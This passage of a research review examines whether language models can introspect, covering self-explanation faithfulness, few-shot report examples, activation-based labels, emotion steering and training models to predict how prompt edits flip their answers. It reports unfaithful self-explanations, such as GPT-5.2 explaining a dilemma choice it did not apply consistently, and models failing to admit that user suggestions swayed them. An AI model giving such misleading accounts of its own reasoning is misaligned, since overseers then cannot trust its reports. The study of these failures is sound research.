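Demonstrations can make answers compete in a similar way. In the experiment with eight "cat" demonstrations, the middle layers of a small Llama model favoured "dog" before later layers overrode it. If a model can learn from 30 examples to report how strongly an answer it doesn't give is present, it might also learn to report that its demonstrations have overridden another answer.

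Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues did not ask for such a report, though their data would have allowed something close to it. They kept only factual questions that the model answered correctly without the contradicting claim, so whenever it answered "New York", deleting the claim would probably have changed the answer. But a model could easily predict that change, since anyone who sees a false claim and an answer that repeats it can guess what the answer would have been without the claim. The effect of demonstrations is much harder to guess from the text, because they are usually correct and seldom state the answer to the new question.

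### Explanations that help others predict the model

If a model has usable information about what drives its answers, its explanations should help others predict what it will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* with 18 models, including some from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered yes-or-no questions (or chose between two actions in a moral dilemma) and explained its answers. Most questions described a person and asked, for example, whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave the company.

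Five other models then predicted how the first would answer a related question, in which one or two features of the case were different, such as the patient's age. They made each prediction once without the explanation and once with it, and saw the original question and answer both times. There were 7,000 such pairs of questions, drawn from seven datasets, and most of the altered cases were real records. Mayne and colleagues measured the benefit of the explanations as a share of the greatest possible improvement:

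normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For instance, if the predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, they gain 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 30%.

Explanations raised accuracy for all 18 models by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11 to 37%. The gain ranged across subjects from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes cases. Randomness in the models' answers explains only part of the shortfall from 100%. The gain was 35% for Gemma-3-27B, whereas a predictor that always named the model's most likely answer would have reached 91%.

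An explanation might help only because it is sensible, no matter which model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They adapted the test from one that Binder and colleagues introduced in 2024. The table shows the normalised gain from each kind of explanation, averaged over the three strongest models in each family.

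| Model family | Model's own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every family, the models' own explanations were better than another model's, and the difference was statistically clear. Part of the advantage could come from a model's access to its own written reasoning, but the Gemma models had an advantage too, and they do not reason in writing before they answer. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. The advantage is small, however. Another model's explanation gave 88 to 95% of the benefit, so a capable outsider who knew the question and the answer could provide most of what helped the predictors.

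Some explanations misled the predictors. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the new case wrong after reading it. This happened in 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen model and in about 6 to 9% for the larger proprietary models. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal, but it swerved when the men and women changed places.

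*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar test with both humans and models as predictors, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive. Neither study tested few-shot reporting. Mayne and colleagues changed facts about the case, and other models made the predictions after reading the explanation. Their study supports the premise that models can put useful information about their own behaviour into words, but it has no bearing on whether example reports would bring out more of it.

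### Do report examples improve predictions about prompt changes?

No published study seems to have measured how well a model predicts the effect of a prompt change both with and without report examples. A few-shot prompt would be a natural baseline for research that trains models for this task, but Karvonen and colleagues compare their trained models with untrained ones and a stronger outside model, and Zeng and colleagues compare theirs with the untrained model. Guo and colleagues sort earlier research on introspection into work that asks models zero-shot and work that fine-tunes them, with no category for few-shot prompts. If a dozen report examples gave much of the improvement that training did, that would support the optimistic view.

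*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) offers some evidence on whether a better prompt is enough, though it tested instructions instead of examples. It asked models for the smallest change to a case that would alter their own answer. In one variant, the prompt gave the model a six-step plan for proposing a change, imagining the altered case in a new conversation, predicting its own answer, and judging the proposal by that prediction. The models followed the plan, but overall results hardly changed, and the predictions in their reasoning were often wrong. So these models did not fail merely because they hadn't thought of simulating themselves. Examples with correct answers would have given them evidence of how they actually behave, which the plan lacked.

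Researchers have also added explanations to the examples in few-shot prompts to improve performance on the task itself. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) tested this with four models on six benchmarks, using explanations written by people, by the model itself or by another model. The explanations often improved accuracy on classification tasks. The researchers also ranked the model's own explanations by faithfulness, meaning how accurately they reflect its decision process, and compared prompts that used the most faithful ones with prompts that used a random selection.

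Choosing faithful explanations gave only small average gains, and it reduced performance in some combinations of task and model. The two measures of faithfulness often led to different selections. This would make it hard to build report examples from a model's free-form explanations, because which explanations count as correct would depend on the measure. A yes-or-no question about whether the answer flips avoids this problem, since the experimenter can find the correct reply by running both prompts.

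These results do not count against report examples, because Dhaini and colleagues measured accuracy on the task, not self-prediction. The model's explanations also weren't quite self-reports, because the researchers chose questions it had got wrong zero-shot and then had it explain the correct answer. When they used its original explanations of its wrong answers instead, accuracy was lower on average. A good self-report should describe what produced the wrong answer, so the examples that best teach a task may not teach self-report well.

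They also swapped explanations at random between demonstrations and found that some of the benefit remained, so that part didn't depend on each explanation fitting its example. Similarly, report examples might improve a model's self-predictions by showing it the format or usual length of a reply, even if they taught it nothing about its own behaviour.

### From an internal state to a missing demonstration

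The labels in the two activation studies describe a single run. A model that reports the dominance of "New York" is reporting a quantity present while it processes the prompt. Whether demonstrations flip an answer depends on two runs, and the run without them has not happened when the user asks. Report examples can teach a model to detect flips from its activations only if the activations in the run with demonstrations reliably differ between cases that flip and cases that don't.

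Some prompts may produce a signal that separates flips from non-flips, but none of the studies in this section looked for one. The overridden "dog" in the middle layers is a candidate, because a model that still computes its zero-shot answer before giving a different one has information it might report. But that result came from a small model on a simple task, with eight identical labels. If demonstrations instead change how the model reads the new review from the start, the zero-shot answer may not appear at any layer. Even if a signal exists, the model may be unable to report it. Ji-An and colleagues' model did best on directions that had a clear meaning or accounted for much of the variation in its activations, and a signal for flips might have neither property.

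The number of examples could also be a problem. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues needed 30 short questions to get modest accuracy. Thirty report examples about deleting demonstrations, each with four labelled reviews and a fifth to classify, would put 150 reviews in the prompt, 120 of them with labels. The model would have to predict the effect of removing four labelled reviews while 120 others remained in the prompt. Describing the reviews instead of reproducing them would shorten the prompt. But in Ji-An and colleagues' method, each label comes directly after the sentence that produced the activations, so the model can connect the two. With only a description, the activations produced by the reviews themselves would be missing, so the model would have to learn from the words alone.

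## The case that models take their reports from the examples and the text

A model may learn to base its reports on the words alone, even when its activations carry useful information. It could judge the case from its text or continue a pattern in the report examples. On this view, the correct reports so far can be explained without inner access, though models may still have it.

### Stating a rule that the prompt already shows

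In a study of few-shot classification, *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) showed models 64 short strings of words and digits, each labelled "True" or "False" by a simple rule, such as whether the string contains the word "lizard". One task was to label a new string, and another was to state the rule. A stated rule counted as correct if it closely matched the model's own classifications, including its classifications of strings altered to test the exact rule, for instance by misspelling the key word.

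For each model, the researchers used the three rules it applied most accurately. GPT-3 labelled 99% of ordinary strings and 90% of altered ones correctly, but stated the rule correctly only 7% of the time. For GPT-4, the figures were 100%, 93% and 72%. GPT-3 could therefore follow a pattern in its demonstrations without being able to state it. Even after the researchers trained it to apply ten rules reliably, it never stated any of them correctly. Further training on correct statements still left it at 0% on seven of the ten.

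A careful reader could work out the rule from the 64 strings without seeing GPT-4's answers, so GPT-4's success doesn't show that it examined how it classifies strings. Sherburn and colleagues concede that their method cannot distinguish introspection from writing the most probable continuation.

### Predicting activation labels from the words

Labels computed from a model's activations seem like a better test, because the prompt doesn't show the activations. Singh and colleagues tested whether these labels can also be predicted from the text. For Ji-An and colleagues' task, Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the average of each sentence's input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words before the model processes them in context. The classifiers therefore had information about the sentence's words but not about how the model processed them.

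The comparison used Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, with labels from the first principal component. Classifiers trained on 100 to 400 sentences were typically at least as accurate as the models given the same number of examples in the prompt. Singh and colleagues plot these accuracies without listing them, and report similar results for other components.

They do give figures for Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues' task. In that task, the model labels how strongly its activations encode a stored answer, such as "Paris", and a false answer from the prompt, such as "Rome". The classifiers received the embeddings of just two names, either the subject and the false answer (France and Rome) or the true and false answers (Paris and Rome). The table gives accuracy on test questions with equal numbers of low, middle and high labels, so random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

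| Predictor | Llama 3 70B, stored answer | Llama 3 70B, prompt's answer | Gemma 3 27B, stored answer | Gemma 3 27B, prompt's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 47% | 39% | 45% | 41% |
| Classifier given subject and false answer | 49% | 51% | 53% | 50% |
| Classifier given true and false answers | 50% | 54% | 52% | 48% |

The classifiers scored higher in every column, although they never saw the question or the source of the false claim. Singh and colleagues suggest that the classifiers use simple properties such as how common a name is, since models recall facts about common names more reliably. The comparison favours the classifiers because they learned from 450 questions, while the models had 30 examples. It still shows that two names contain enough information to match the models' accuracy, but not that the models relied on that information.

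In a second control, Singh and colleagues made a sentence's meaning unhelpful for predicting its label. They randomly shuffled the moral labels that Ji-An and colleagues had used to derive one of their directions, then fitted the direction again. The new direction still gives every sentence a definite score, but the score no longer follows a moral judgement. Both Llama models had predicted the original labels well above chance, but on the relabelled version their accuracy fell close to what they would get by always giving the more common label.

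Singh and colleagues conclude that the original success could have been ordinary moral classification. That is plausible, but the relabelled control can also be explained another way. A person can tell that they are angry but not how fast an arbitrary set of their neurons is firing, and a model's inner access might likewise be limited to states that matter in its processing. Failure on a meaningless direction would then be weak evidence about how the model succeeded on a meaningful one. Singh and colleagues also assume that the text is uninformative about the new labels, but they ran their input-only classifiers on the principal-component labels, not the new ones.

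### When a label is private to the model

Behind both controls is a condition that Singh and colleagues state in terms of information. Let *t* be the text, *h*(*t*) the hidden states it produces, and *y* the label, which the experimenter computes from the hidden states by some rule *g*:

*y* = *g*(*h*(*t*))

A test of privileged access needs labels that are hard to predict from the text but easy to predict from the model's hidden states.

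If we take this condition literally, no informative label can meet it. For a fixed model, the text determines the hidden states and the hidden states determine the label, so someone with the text, a copy of the model and enough computing power could work the label out. With two equally common labels, both quantities equal exactly one bit. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that hidden states cannot add information about the text. They mean information about how this particular model processes the text, which an outsider without the weights cannot recover. The condition therefore has to be relative to some outsider, and a better classifier may predict a label that a simple one cannot.

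The condition also applies to questions about removing demonstrations. If anyone can predict the flips from something visible, such as unusual labels, a model's success is not evidence of inner access. The test is more informative if the experimenter picks prompts that look alike but have different outcomes. Even then, Singh and colleagues would not call success introspection. A model that classifies the sentiment of a review also bases its reply on its hidden states, but nobody takes that reply as a report about the model.

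Singh and colleagues raise a similar doubt about injected "thoughts". In Lindsey's experiment, researchers add a pattern that represents a concept to a model's activations and ask whether it detects an injected thought. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt introduced the concept instead, with sentences such as "You are obsessed with" followed by the concept. When the only choices were an injection or nothing, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B detected some real injections with few false alarms, but they also reported injections when only the text had been manipulated. When a third choice for manipulated text was added, neither model could reliably distinguish it from an injection. Nor could Qwen2.5-72B, which had detected almost nothing in the first version. This suggests that the models detect that something is unusual, but not that someone has altered their activations. However,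 the injections used for Llama were at layer 2, in a search that ran up to layer 79. A change that early may resemble a change to the input, which would make the two unusually hard to distinguish.

### Changing the report examples

If reports come from the examples, replacing the examples should change the reports even when the state being reported stays the same. Konrad tested this on three small open models in a 2026 workshop paper, *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*. The models reported on an emotion-like state that the experimenter can produce by steering, which means adding a direction for joy, anger, fear or calm to the model's activations. Each trial had a target emotion, which the question named, and a different source emotion, which supplied misleading examples.

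1. Steer the model towards the target, say joy, and ask a question such as "How do you feel right now?" Record the answer *Y*(target).
2. Steer it towards the source, say anger, ask the same question and record *Y*(source).
3. Turn the steering off and ask the model to predict the exact answer it would give under joy steering. Record this report *R*.
4. Repeat step 3 with report examples in the prompt. They pair similar questions with answers the model gave under anger steering, but don't mention anger.

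Konrad measures the effect by *source pull*:

source pull = *S*(*R*, *Y*(source)) − *S*(*R*, *Y*(target))

Here *S* is the overlap between two answers' content words, after removing common words and generic emotion words. It equals twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two sets. If a report and the source answer have six content words each and share three, *S* is 0.5. If the target answer has four and shares one with the report, *S* is 0.2, and the source pull is +0.3. A positive source pull means the report is closer to the source answer, which was given under the wrong emotion.

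Each figure in the table is an average over 240 trials, with 20 questions for each of 12 pairs of emotions. Prompts that included examples had four. In the last three rows, the model had to name the emotion behind the examples before answering, so those rows are comparable only with each other.

| Reply format | Report examples | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | None | −0.025 | −0.022 | −0.012 |
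| Answer only | Wrong emotion, unlabelled | +0.030 | +0.044 | +0.114 |
| Answer only | *Difference* | *+0.055* | *+0.066* | *+0.126* |
| Emotion, then answer | Wrong emotion, unlabelled | +0.012 | +0.053 | +0.067 |
| Emotion, then answer | Wrong emotion, correctly labelled | −0.002 | −0.016 | +0.010 |
| Emotion, then answer | Wrong emotion, labelled as the target | −0.010 | +0.094 | +0.041 |

The wrong examples shifted all three models' reports towards the wrong answer. With eight examples instead of four, the shift rose to about +0.11 in Qwen and Gemma and +0.18 in Llama. When Konrad kept the example questions but blanked out the answers, the shift was close to zero or negative.

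Labels also mattered. When the prompt correctly named the emotion that had produced the examples, the pull was statistically indistinguishable from zero in all three models. When it falsely named the target emotion, Gemma and Llama moved towards the wrong answer, but Qwen did not. Some of this is instruction-following, because the prompt with correct labels also told the model to ignore the examples' content, and the one with false labels told it to use the examples.

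The effect is small compared with that of steering itself. Answers produced by steering towards the target had a source pull of −0.957 in Qwen, −0.751 in Gemma and −0.900 in Llama, so the differences in the table are about 6%, 9% and 14% of those values. Without examples, the reports had a source pull of −0.025 to −0.012, far from the target answers, so the models could hardly predict their steered answers. The experiment therefore shows that examples can influence poor self-predictions, but not that they can override good ones.

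Word overlap is a crude measure of what a report means. In one trial that Konrad presents as typical for Llama, the source answer begins "I'm a computer program", and the report begins "I'm functioning within predetermined parameters". The full sentences share no whole words except "I'm" and "and", yet the source pull is +0.087. In the most extreme trial, where fear was the source emotion, the report copied the source answer's "mix of excitement and anxiety" almost word for word, and the pull was +0.627. The averages may therefore mix real copying with chance similarities in wording. Konrad also tested only four emotion-like states, in models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

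### Why accuracy cannot identify the mechanism

Even if the models had predicted their steered answers well, accuracy with one set of examples would not have shown how they did it. Suppose a model with real inner access is asked whether removing its demonstrations would change its answer, and it replies "yes" to a certain prompt 70% of the time. A second reporter that only uses a lookup table could draw a random number between 0 and 1 for that prompt and output "yes" if the number is below 0.7. With an entry for every possible prompt, it would give the same replies equally often and be just as accurate, without using any hidden state. Konrad gives a general version of this argument that holds for any pattern of replies.

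The two reporters behave differently only under intervention. If an experimenter alters the hidden state and leaves the prompt unchanged, only the first reporter's replies can change. The complementary test replaces the report examples while keeping the state in question fixed, and Konrad argues that benchmarks for self-reports should include it. A model fails if wrong examples produce a source pull that is clearly above zero. Passing would not establish inner access, since a table or a model that always answered from general knowledge could also ignore the report examples.

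### Edits that should flip the answer

If models report from general knowledge, they should do well where that knowledge gives the correct report and badly where the correct report depends on their own particular behaviour. Research in which models edit a case to flip their own answer provides some evidence of this, though the edits change the facts or wording of the case rather than the demonstrations.

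*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, an earlier study led by Mayne, tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3. The models judged whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient has heart disease. For each question, the researchers ran each model on every combination of a few features, between 1,600 and 1,936 cases, which showed exactly where its answers changed. They then asked the model to revise each case so that its own answer would change to the other one, and checked the revision in a new conversation.

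Without further instructions, the models nearly always managed to flip their answers, but they changed the inputs far more than necessary. On heart disease, o3's revisions went, on average, half the span of the data past the nearest case that would have flipped its answer. When it had to raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house available in 46% of cases. Anyone who knows that bigger houses cost more could do the same without knowing anything about o3. The smallest sufficient change, however, depends on where the model's own answer switches. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the average success rate on income fell from 97% to 36%.

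Randomness and bad arithmetic don't explain these failures. When the researchers reworded the income question 50 times, 91% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed revisions failed under every wording. In a separate test, o3 always picked the closest of four cases by the study's measure of distance. The researchers also read 30 samples of a DeepSeek-R1 model's reasoning about house prices and found no explicit attempt to predict its own answers. The six-step plan for self-prediction raised the model's success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and its successful revisions were slightly less minimal.

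Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, asked seven models to edit inputs from six datasets so that the models' own answers would change. Success depended heavily on the task. On film reviews, five of the models flipped their own answer with at least 92% of their edits. On school mathematics problems, where the edit had to produce a specified new answer, the seven models' success rates ranged from 0 to 13%. Asked to revise a problem so that its answer would be 25, Llama-3.1-70B wrote one whose correct answer was 22, then answered 26. Such failures may reflect weak arithmetic as much as poor self-knowledge.

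When the earlier conversation, including the specified answer, stayed in the prompt during the check, success on the mathematics problems rose from 0% to 86% for Mistral's 24-billion-weight model and from 6% to 85% for Gemma 2 27B. The models had probably copied the requested number instead of solving the revised problem. On other tasks, keeping the conversation sometimes lowered success. An experimenter who checks a self-prediction therefore has to run the edited prompt in a fresh conversation, or the prediction may influence the answer meant to test it.

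Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) found in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* that larger models are better at this kind of editing. Across ten Llama and Qwen models, the share of edits that flipped the model's answer rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. But the tasks were judging film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and replacing "terrible" with "great" would flip almost any competent model's judgement of a review. Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to identify the reasons for their answers before editing. This made the edits smaller and closer to the passages that people had marked as important, so the explanations looked better, but the edits flipped the answer less often, so the explanations were no more accurate about the model.

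Finding an edit is harder than predicting the effect of a given one, because the model has to search through many possible changes. A model that fails in this way might therefore still be right about the effect of deleting four reviews that the user points to. But these failures do show that a model can use general knowledge to produce successful edits with very little information about its own behaviour.

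### What the view has not ruled out

A report can depend on both the text and an internal state. Even if a model and a classifier are each right on 60 of 100 questions, they may be right on quite different ones. If so, the model has information that the classifier lacks, though that could come from a better reading of the text. Singh and colleagues themselves say that their findings don't exclude some introspective ability.

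The result hardest to reconcile with this view comes from Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues' injection experiment, in which the model's labels shifted although the text stayed the same. Singh and colleagues reply that the model may compute its label from the two competing names, and that the injection disturbs this computation. The report would then depend on activations, but through ordinary classification rather than self-monitoring.

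Reports that change with the examples may still be partly grounded. Konrad's unlabelled examples came directly before a request to predict an answer under joy steering, so a sensible reader would assume that joy steering had produced them. The model was also unsteered when it reported, so it had no altered state to draw on. Relying on the examples was therefore reasonable, even though they were misleading.

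Report examples should also influence the replies of a model that uses real but weak internal evidence. Suppose a model has an internal signal that is twice as likely to occur when deleting the demonstrations would flip its answer as when it would not. If the report examples suggest that 10% of answers flip, the signal raises the odds of a flip from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of 18%, and the best reply is "no". If the examples suggest that half of all answers flip, the same signal raises the odds from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of 67%, and the best reply is "yes".

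Requiring a grounded report to stay exactly the same when the examples change is therefore too strict. Konrad allows that a grounded mechanism may also respond to the examples, and asks whether the internal state or the prompt has more influence when both vary. An experimenter would need to vary the two separately and check whether reports still follow the internal state when the examples are held fixed.

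## The case that self-prediction is a learned skill that needs no inner access

A model could learn how its answers respond to prompt edits from a large record of edits and their measured effects. Similarly, a commuter who has logged her travel times for a year can predict tomorrow's trip quite well without knowing much about how she drives. Someone who asks a model whether four labelled reviews changed its answer usually just wants the right reply. On this view, it matters little whether the model gets that reply from its hidden states or from the text of the prompt.

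Such a record is easy to produce, because an experimenter can make many labelled questions without a theory of what happened inside the model. If the model has a usable internal signal, training on outcomes will reward it for using that signal. But accuracy could rise even without one, because a model has patterns of behavior that other models don't share, and it can learn these from data as it learns anything else.

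### What models get wrong without this training

Zeng and colleagues built a benchmark of nine tasks. In three of them, the model predicts whether an edit to the prompt will flip its answer, how often it will, or which of three edits is most likely to. In a fourth, the model predicts which of a prompt's three parts would change its answer most if removed. In the other five, it must write an edit that flips its answer, predict its full output, estimate how often it will be correct, estimate how often a certain feature will appear in its output, or recall the confidence it reported earlier. The prompts come from existing question sets on mathematics, programming, safety and social bias. Most of the 17 hand-written edits add an instruction or a remark.

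Of these tasks, removing one of a prompt's three parts is the most similar to removing demonstrations. In one case, the prompt asks how many hours two people need to finish a 360-piece puzzle, and ends with an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculation suggests. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the correct answer, 1, in all five runs, ignoring the instruction. But when asked which part mattered most, it chose that instruction. Removing the instruction did not change the answer, while removing the request for an answer in hours changed it every time, usually to 60.

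GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made a similar mistake on the arithmetic problem with the false remark about someone's weight. They predicted no change, explaining that they would disregard the remark and calculate the weight from the relationship stated in the problem, as a careful solver would. In the actual runs, both noticed the contradiction but usually treated the remark as overriding the calculation.

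These models relied on plausible assumptions about models in general, such as that an explicit instruction will have an effect. Feedback could correct such assumptions, since a model trained on the results of many edits could learn which odd instructions it tends to ignore and which false remarks it tends to accept.

DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of 18 models, had an average skill score of 0.147 over the nine tasks. Even this modest average depends heavily on two tasks, predicting the full output and writing an edit that flips the answer. The benchmark sets the dummy predictor's score to zero on both, so any partial success counts as skill. Qwen3-8B, for example, scored 0.49 and 0.57 on these two tasks but averaged −0.01 on the other seven.

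### Rewarding correct predictions

Zeng and colleagues then trained three open models. To make the training questions, they had another model edit prompts from roughly 100 public datasets, none of them used in the benchmark. Each edit was meant either to change the target model's answer or to leave it the same. The target model answered both versions of each prompt, and if an edit didn't have the intended effect, the other model revised it. For Llama-3.1-8B, this produced between 1,088 and 1,275 training examples per task.

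Training used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several replies to each question and becomes more likely to give the ones that earn higher rewards. A reply earned up to 1 point for agreeing with the measured outcome and 0.5 for following the required format. The table shows skill scores on the benchmark before and after training.

| Task | Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
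|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all nine | None | −0.007 | +0.108 | +0.080 |
| Average of all nine | All tasks | +0.092 | +0.120 | +0.127 |
| Does the edit flip the answer? | None | −0.107 | −0.068 | +0.082 |
| Does the edit flip the answer? | All tasks | −0.003 | −0.089 | −0.027 |
| Does the edit flip the answer? | This task only | −0.021 | −0.087 | +0.013 |
| Which removed part matters most? | None | −0.026 | +0.030 | +0.032 |
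| Which removed part matters most? | All tasks | −0.018 | +0.041 | +0.102 |
| Which removed part matters most? | This task only | −0.003 | +0.074 | +0.137 |

All three averages rose, and so did the scores for identifying the most important part. But after training on all the tasks, none of the models beat the dummy predictor at predicting whether an edit flips the answer, which is the task closest to the question about demonstrations, and GPT-OSS-20B got worse at it. Without the two tasks on which the dummy predictor scores zero, the average skill of Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS rose from −0.10, −0.01 and −0.03 to almost exactly zero.

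The flip scores may understate what the models learned, since skill scores can be low despite real ability when one answer is much more common. The training data, at least for Llama, also contained nearly equal numbers of flips and non-flips. If flips were rarer in the benchmark, the models could have learned to predict them too often.

Part of the improvement, however, came from fewer unusable replies, which had little to do with self-prediction. The benchmark gives no credit for a reply in the wrong format, and GPT-OSS-20B at first often ran out of space before answering. Zeng and colleagues estimate that better predictions accounted for 38% of the rise in raw scores for GPT-OSS-20B, 45% for Llama and 88% for Qwen, which had the smallest gain.

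They also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce replies written by someone else. Llama-3.1-8B learned to estimate how often an edit would flip its answer about as well with this method as with reinforcement learning (AUROC of 0.73 and 0.70, respectively). But it scored worse than the untrained model on the whole benchmark, because it often wrote gibberish when the question took another form. Supervised fine-tuning also lowered Qwen3-8B's average skill from 0.108 to −0.019. Reinforcement learning on estimating flip rates alone, without the supervised stage, raised it from 0.108 to 0.129.

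The skill was therefore trainable, but how far it generalized depended on the training method. Both methods used the same kind of measured outcomes, so this is some evidence against the idea that a model only needs to see how edits change its answers. The difference between methods matters less for report examples, which leave the weights unchanged and so cannot do lasting damage of this kind.

### Training on edits to real conversations

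The edits in Zeng and colleagues' benchmark were mostly short additions chosen in advance. Karvonen and colleagues used an automatic procedure, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), to look for edits that mattered in real conversations.

1. Run the target model on thousands of prompts, 30 times each. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots.
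2. Have another model read the replies and pick out an unexpected behaviour. It also writes a yes-or-no question for deciding whether any single reply shows that behaviour.
3. Have an investigator model test possible causes by editing the prompt, usually 5 to 15 times, and running each edited version.
4. Have a judge rate how well the results support the investigator's explanation, and discard weak cases.

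In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained code that contained a function called randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 runs, the model misstated the range of numbers the function could return. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 runs. Removing the surrounding code instead hardly changed the error rate, which rose from about 87% to 93%.

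Each experiment can become a claim that an edit changes how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues use a threshold of 50 points for true claims and 15 for false ones, so renaming the parameters gives a true claim and removing the code gives a false one. They exclude results between the thresholds, where random variation could easily have decided the label. The false claims are also fairly hard to dismiss, because the investigator had thought each of those edits worth testing.

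Karvonen and colleagues showed a model one of its own past conversations and a claim about it, and trained the model to reply with only "Yes" or "No". Qwen3-8B was trained on 36,824 claims and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on 40,368, with half the claims true in each case. Qwen3-8B might have learned from a stronger model's choice of experiments, because Claude Opus 4.6 investigated it. That explanation does not apply to Qwen3.5-397B, which investigated itself.

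Both models got better at judging claims from new investigations, including ones based on simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether the models could tell if removing a hint would change their answer, which the training had not targeted. In one version, the hint was a user's opinion of who was in the wrong in a personal conflict the user described. In the other, it was a cue added to a multiple-choice question, such as a professor's opinion. Removing the hint changed the answer in half of the 300 cases in each version. The accuracies in the table were calculated from the published rates of "yes" replies.

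| Model and hint | Training | "Yes" when the answer flips | "Yes" when it doesn't | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | Before | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | After | 82% | 9% | 87% |
| Qwen3-8B, multiple choice | Before | 99% | 99% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B, multiple choice | After | 83% | 53% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | Before | 0% | 0% | 50% |
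| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | After | 11% | 0% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, multiple choice | Before | 19% | 1% | 59% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, multiple choice | After | 45% | 1% | 72% |

Before training, the small model answered "yes" to nearly everything and the large one "no" to nearly everything. Training clearly taught the small model to tell many of the cases apart. The large model still answered "yes" too rarely, which kept its accuracy low even where it could distinguish flips from non-flips.

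The AUROC separates these two problems because it depends only on how a model ranks the cases. Suppose a model gives "yes" probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 in two cases where the answer flips, and 0.2 and 0.1 in two where it doesn't. It replies "no" all four times, so its accuracy is 50%. But it ranks both flips above both non-flips, so its AUROC is a perfect 1. After training, both models had a higher AUROC on the hint question, and Karvonen and colleagues note that the large model's accuracy is well below what its AUROC would allow.

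A model could do well on some of the multiple-choice cases by recognising a correct answer. The cues pointed to random options, sometimes the correct one, and a capable model that answers correctly would often have done so without the cue. Predicting "no change" is then likely to be correct, even if the model has no information about how the cue affected it.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained separate models to explain their behaviour in free text, with less success. The small model's explanations of its answers to the personal conflicts cited the user's opinion as a cause in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed the answer and in 82% of those where it hadn't. The large model's accuracy did rise, from 59% to 68% over the two kinds of hint. On new investigations, the trained explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits, but misled strong ones with specific claims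 that were often wrong.

In a separate experiment, three tools that read a model's activations did not help Claude Opus 4.8 judge claims about Gemma-3-27B. Its AUROC was 0.814 with the conversation alone and 0.808 to 0.812 with a tool. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only suggestive evidence for now, but the result doesn't show that the activations lack the relevant information.

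### Cues that the training did not include

A model that learns to report the effect of one kind of cue may have learned something useful only for that kind. Karvonen and colleagues cite *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026), which trained models to write reasoning that better indicates how they would answer altered prompts. The method improved results by 35 percentage points with planted hints, but by only 2 points in a more general test on benchmark questions. A planted hint is an obvious possible influence, and the answer it would produce is known in advance, whereas neither is true of ordinary questions. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiment, training on varied edits did carry over to hints, so the variety of the training data may matter a great deal.

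Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested transfer between kinds of information more directly. They gave models questions along with information that pointed to a particular answer, such as a user's suggestion, and asked them to end each reply with a line naming the information they had relied on, or "none". To find the correct line, they ran each question four more times without the information. They counted the information as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it but at most once without it. They counted it as not influential if the model did not give the suggested answer with it, or gave that answer at least three times without it. They dropped the remaining cases.

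Eleven frontier models did badly at reporting whether a user's suggestion had influenced their answers. Nine of them credited an influential suggestion only 1 to 31% of the time. GPT-5 mini did so 71% of the time, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. Zhou and colleagues measure performance by balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on influential suggestions and its accuracy on non-influential ones. A model that always or never credits the suggestion would score 0.50, and the best of the eleven scored 0.66.

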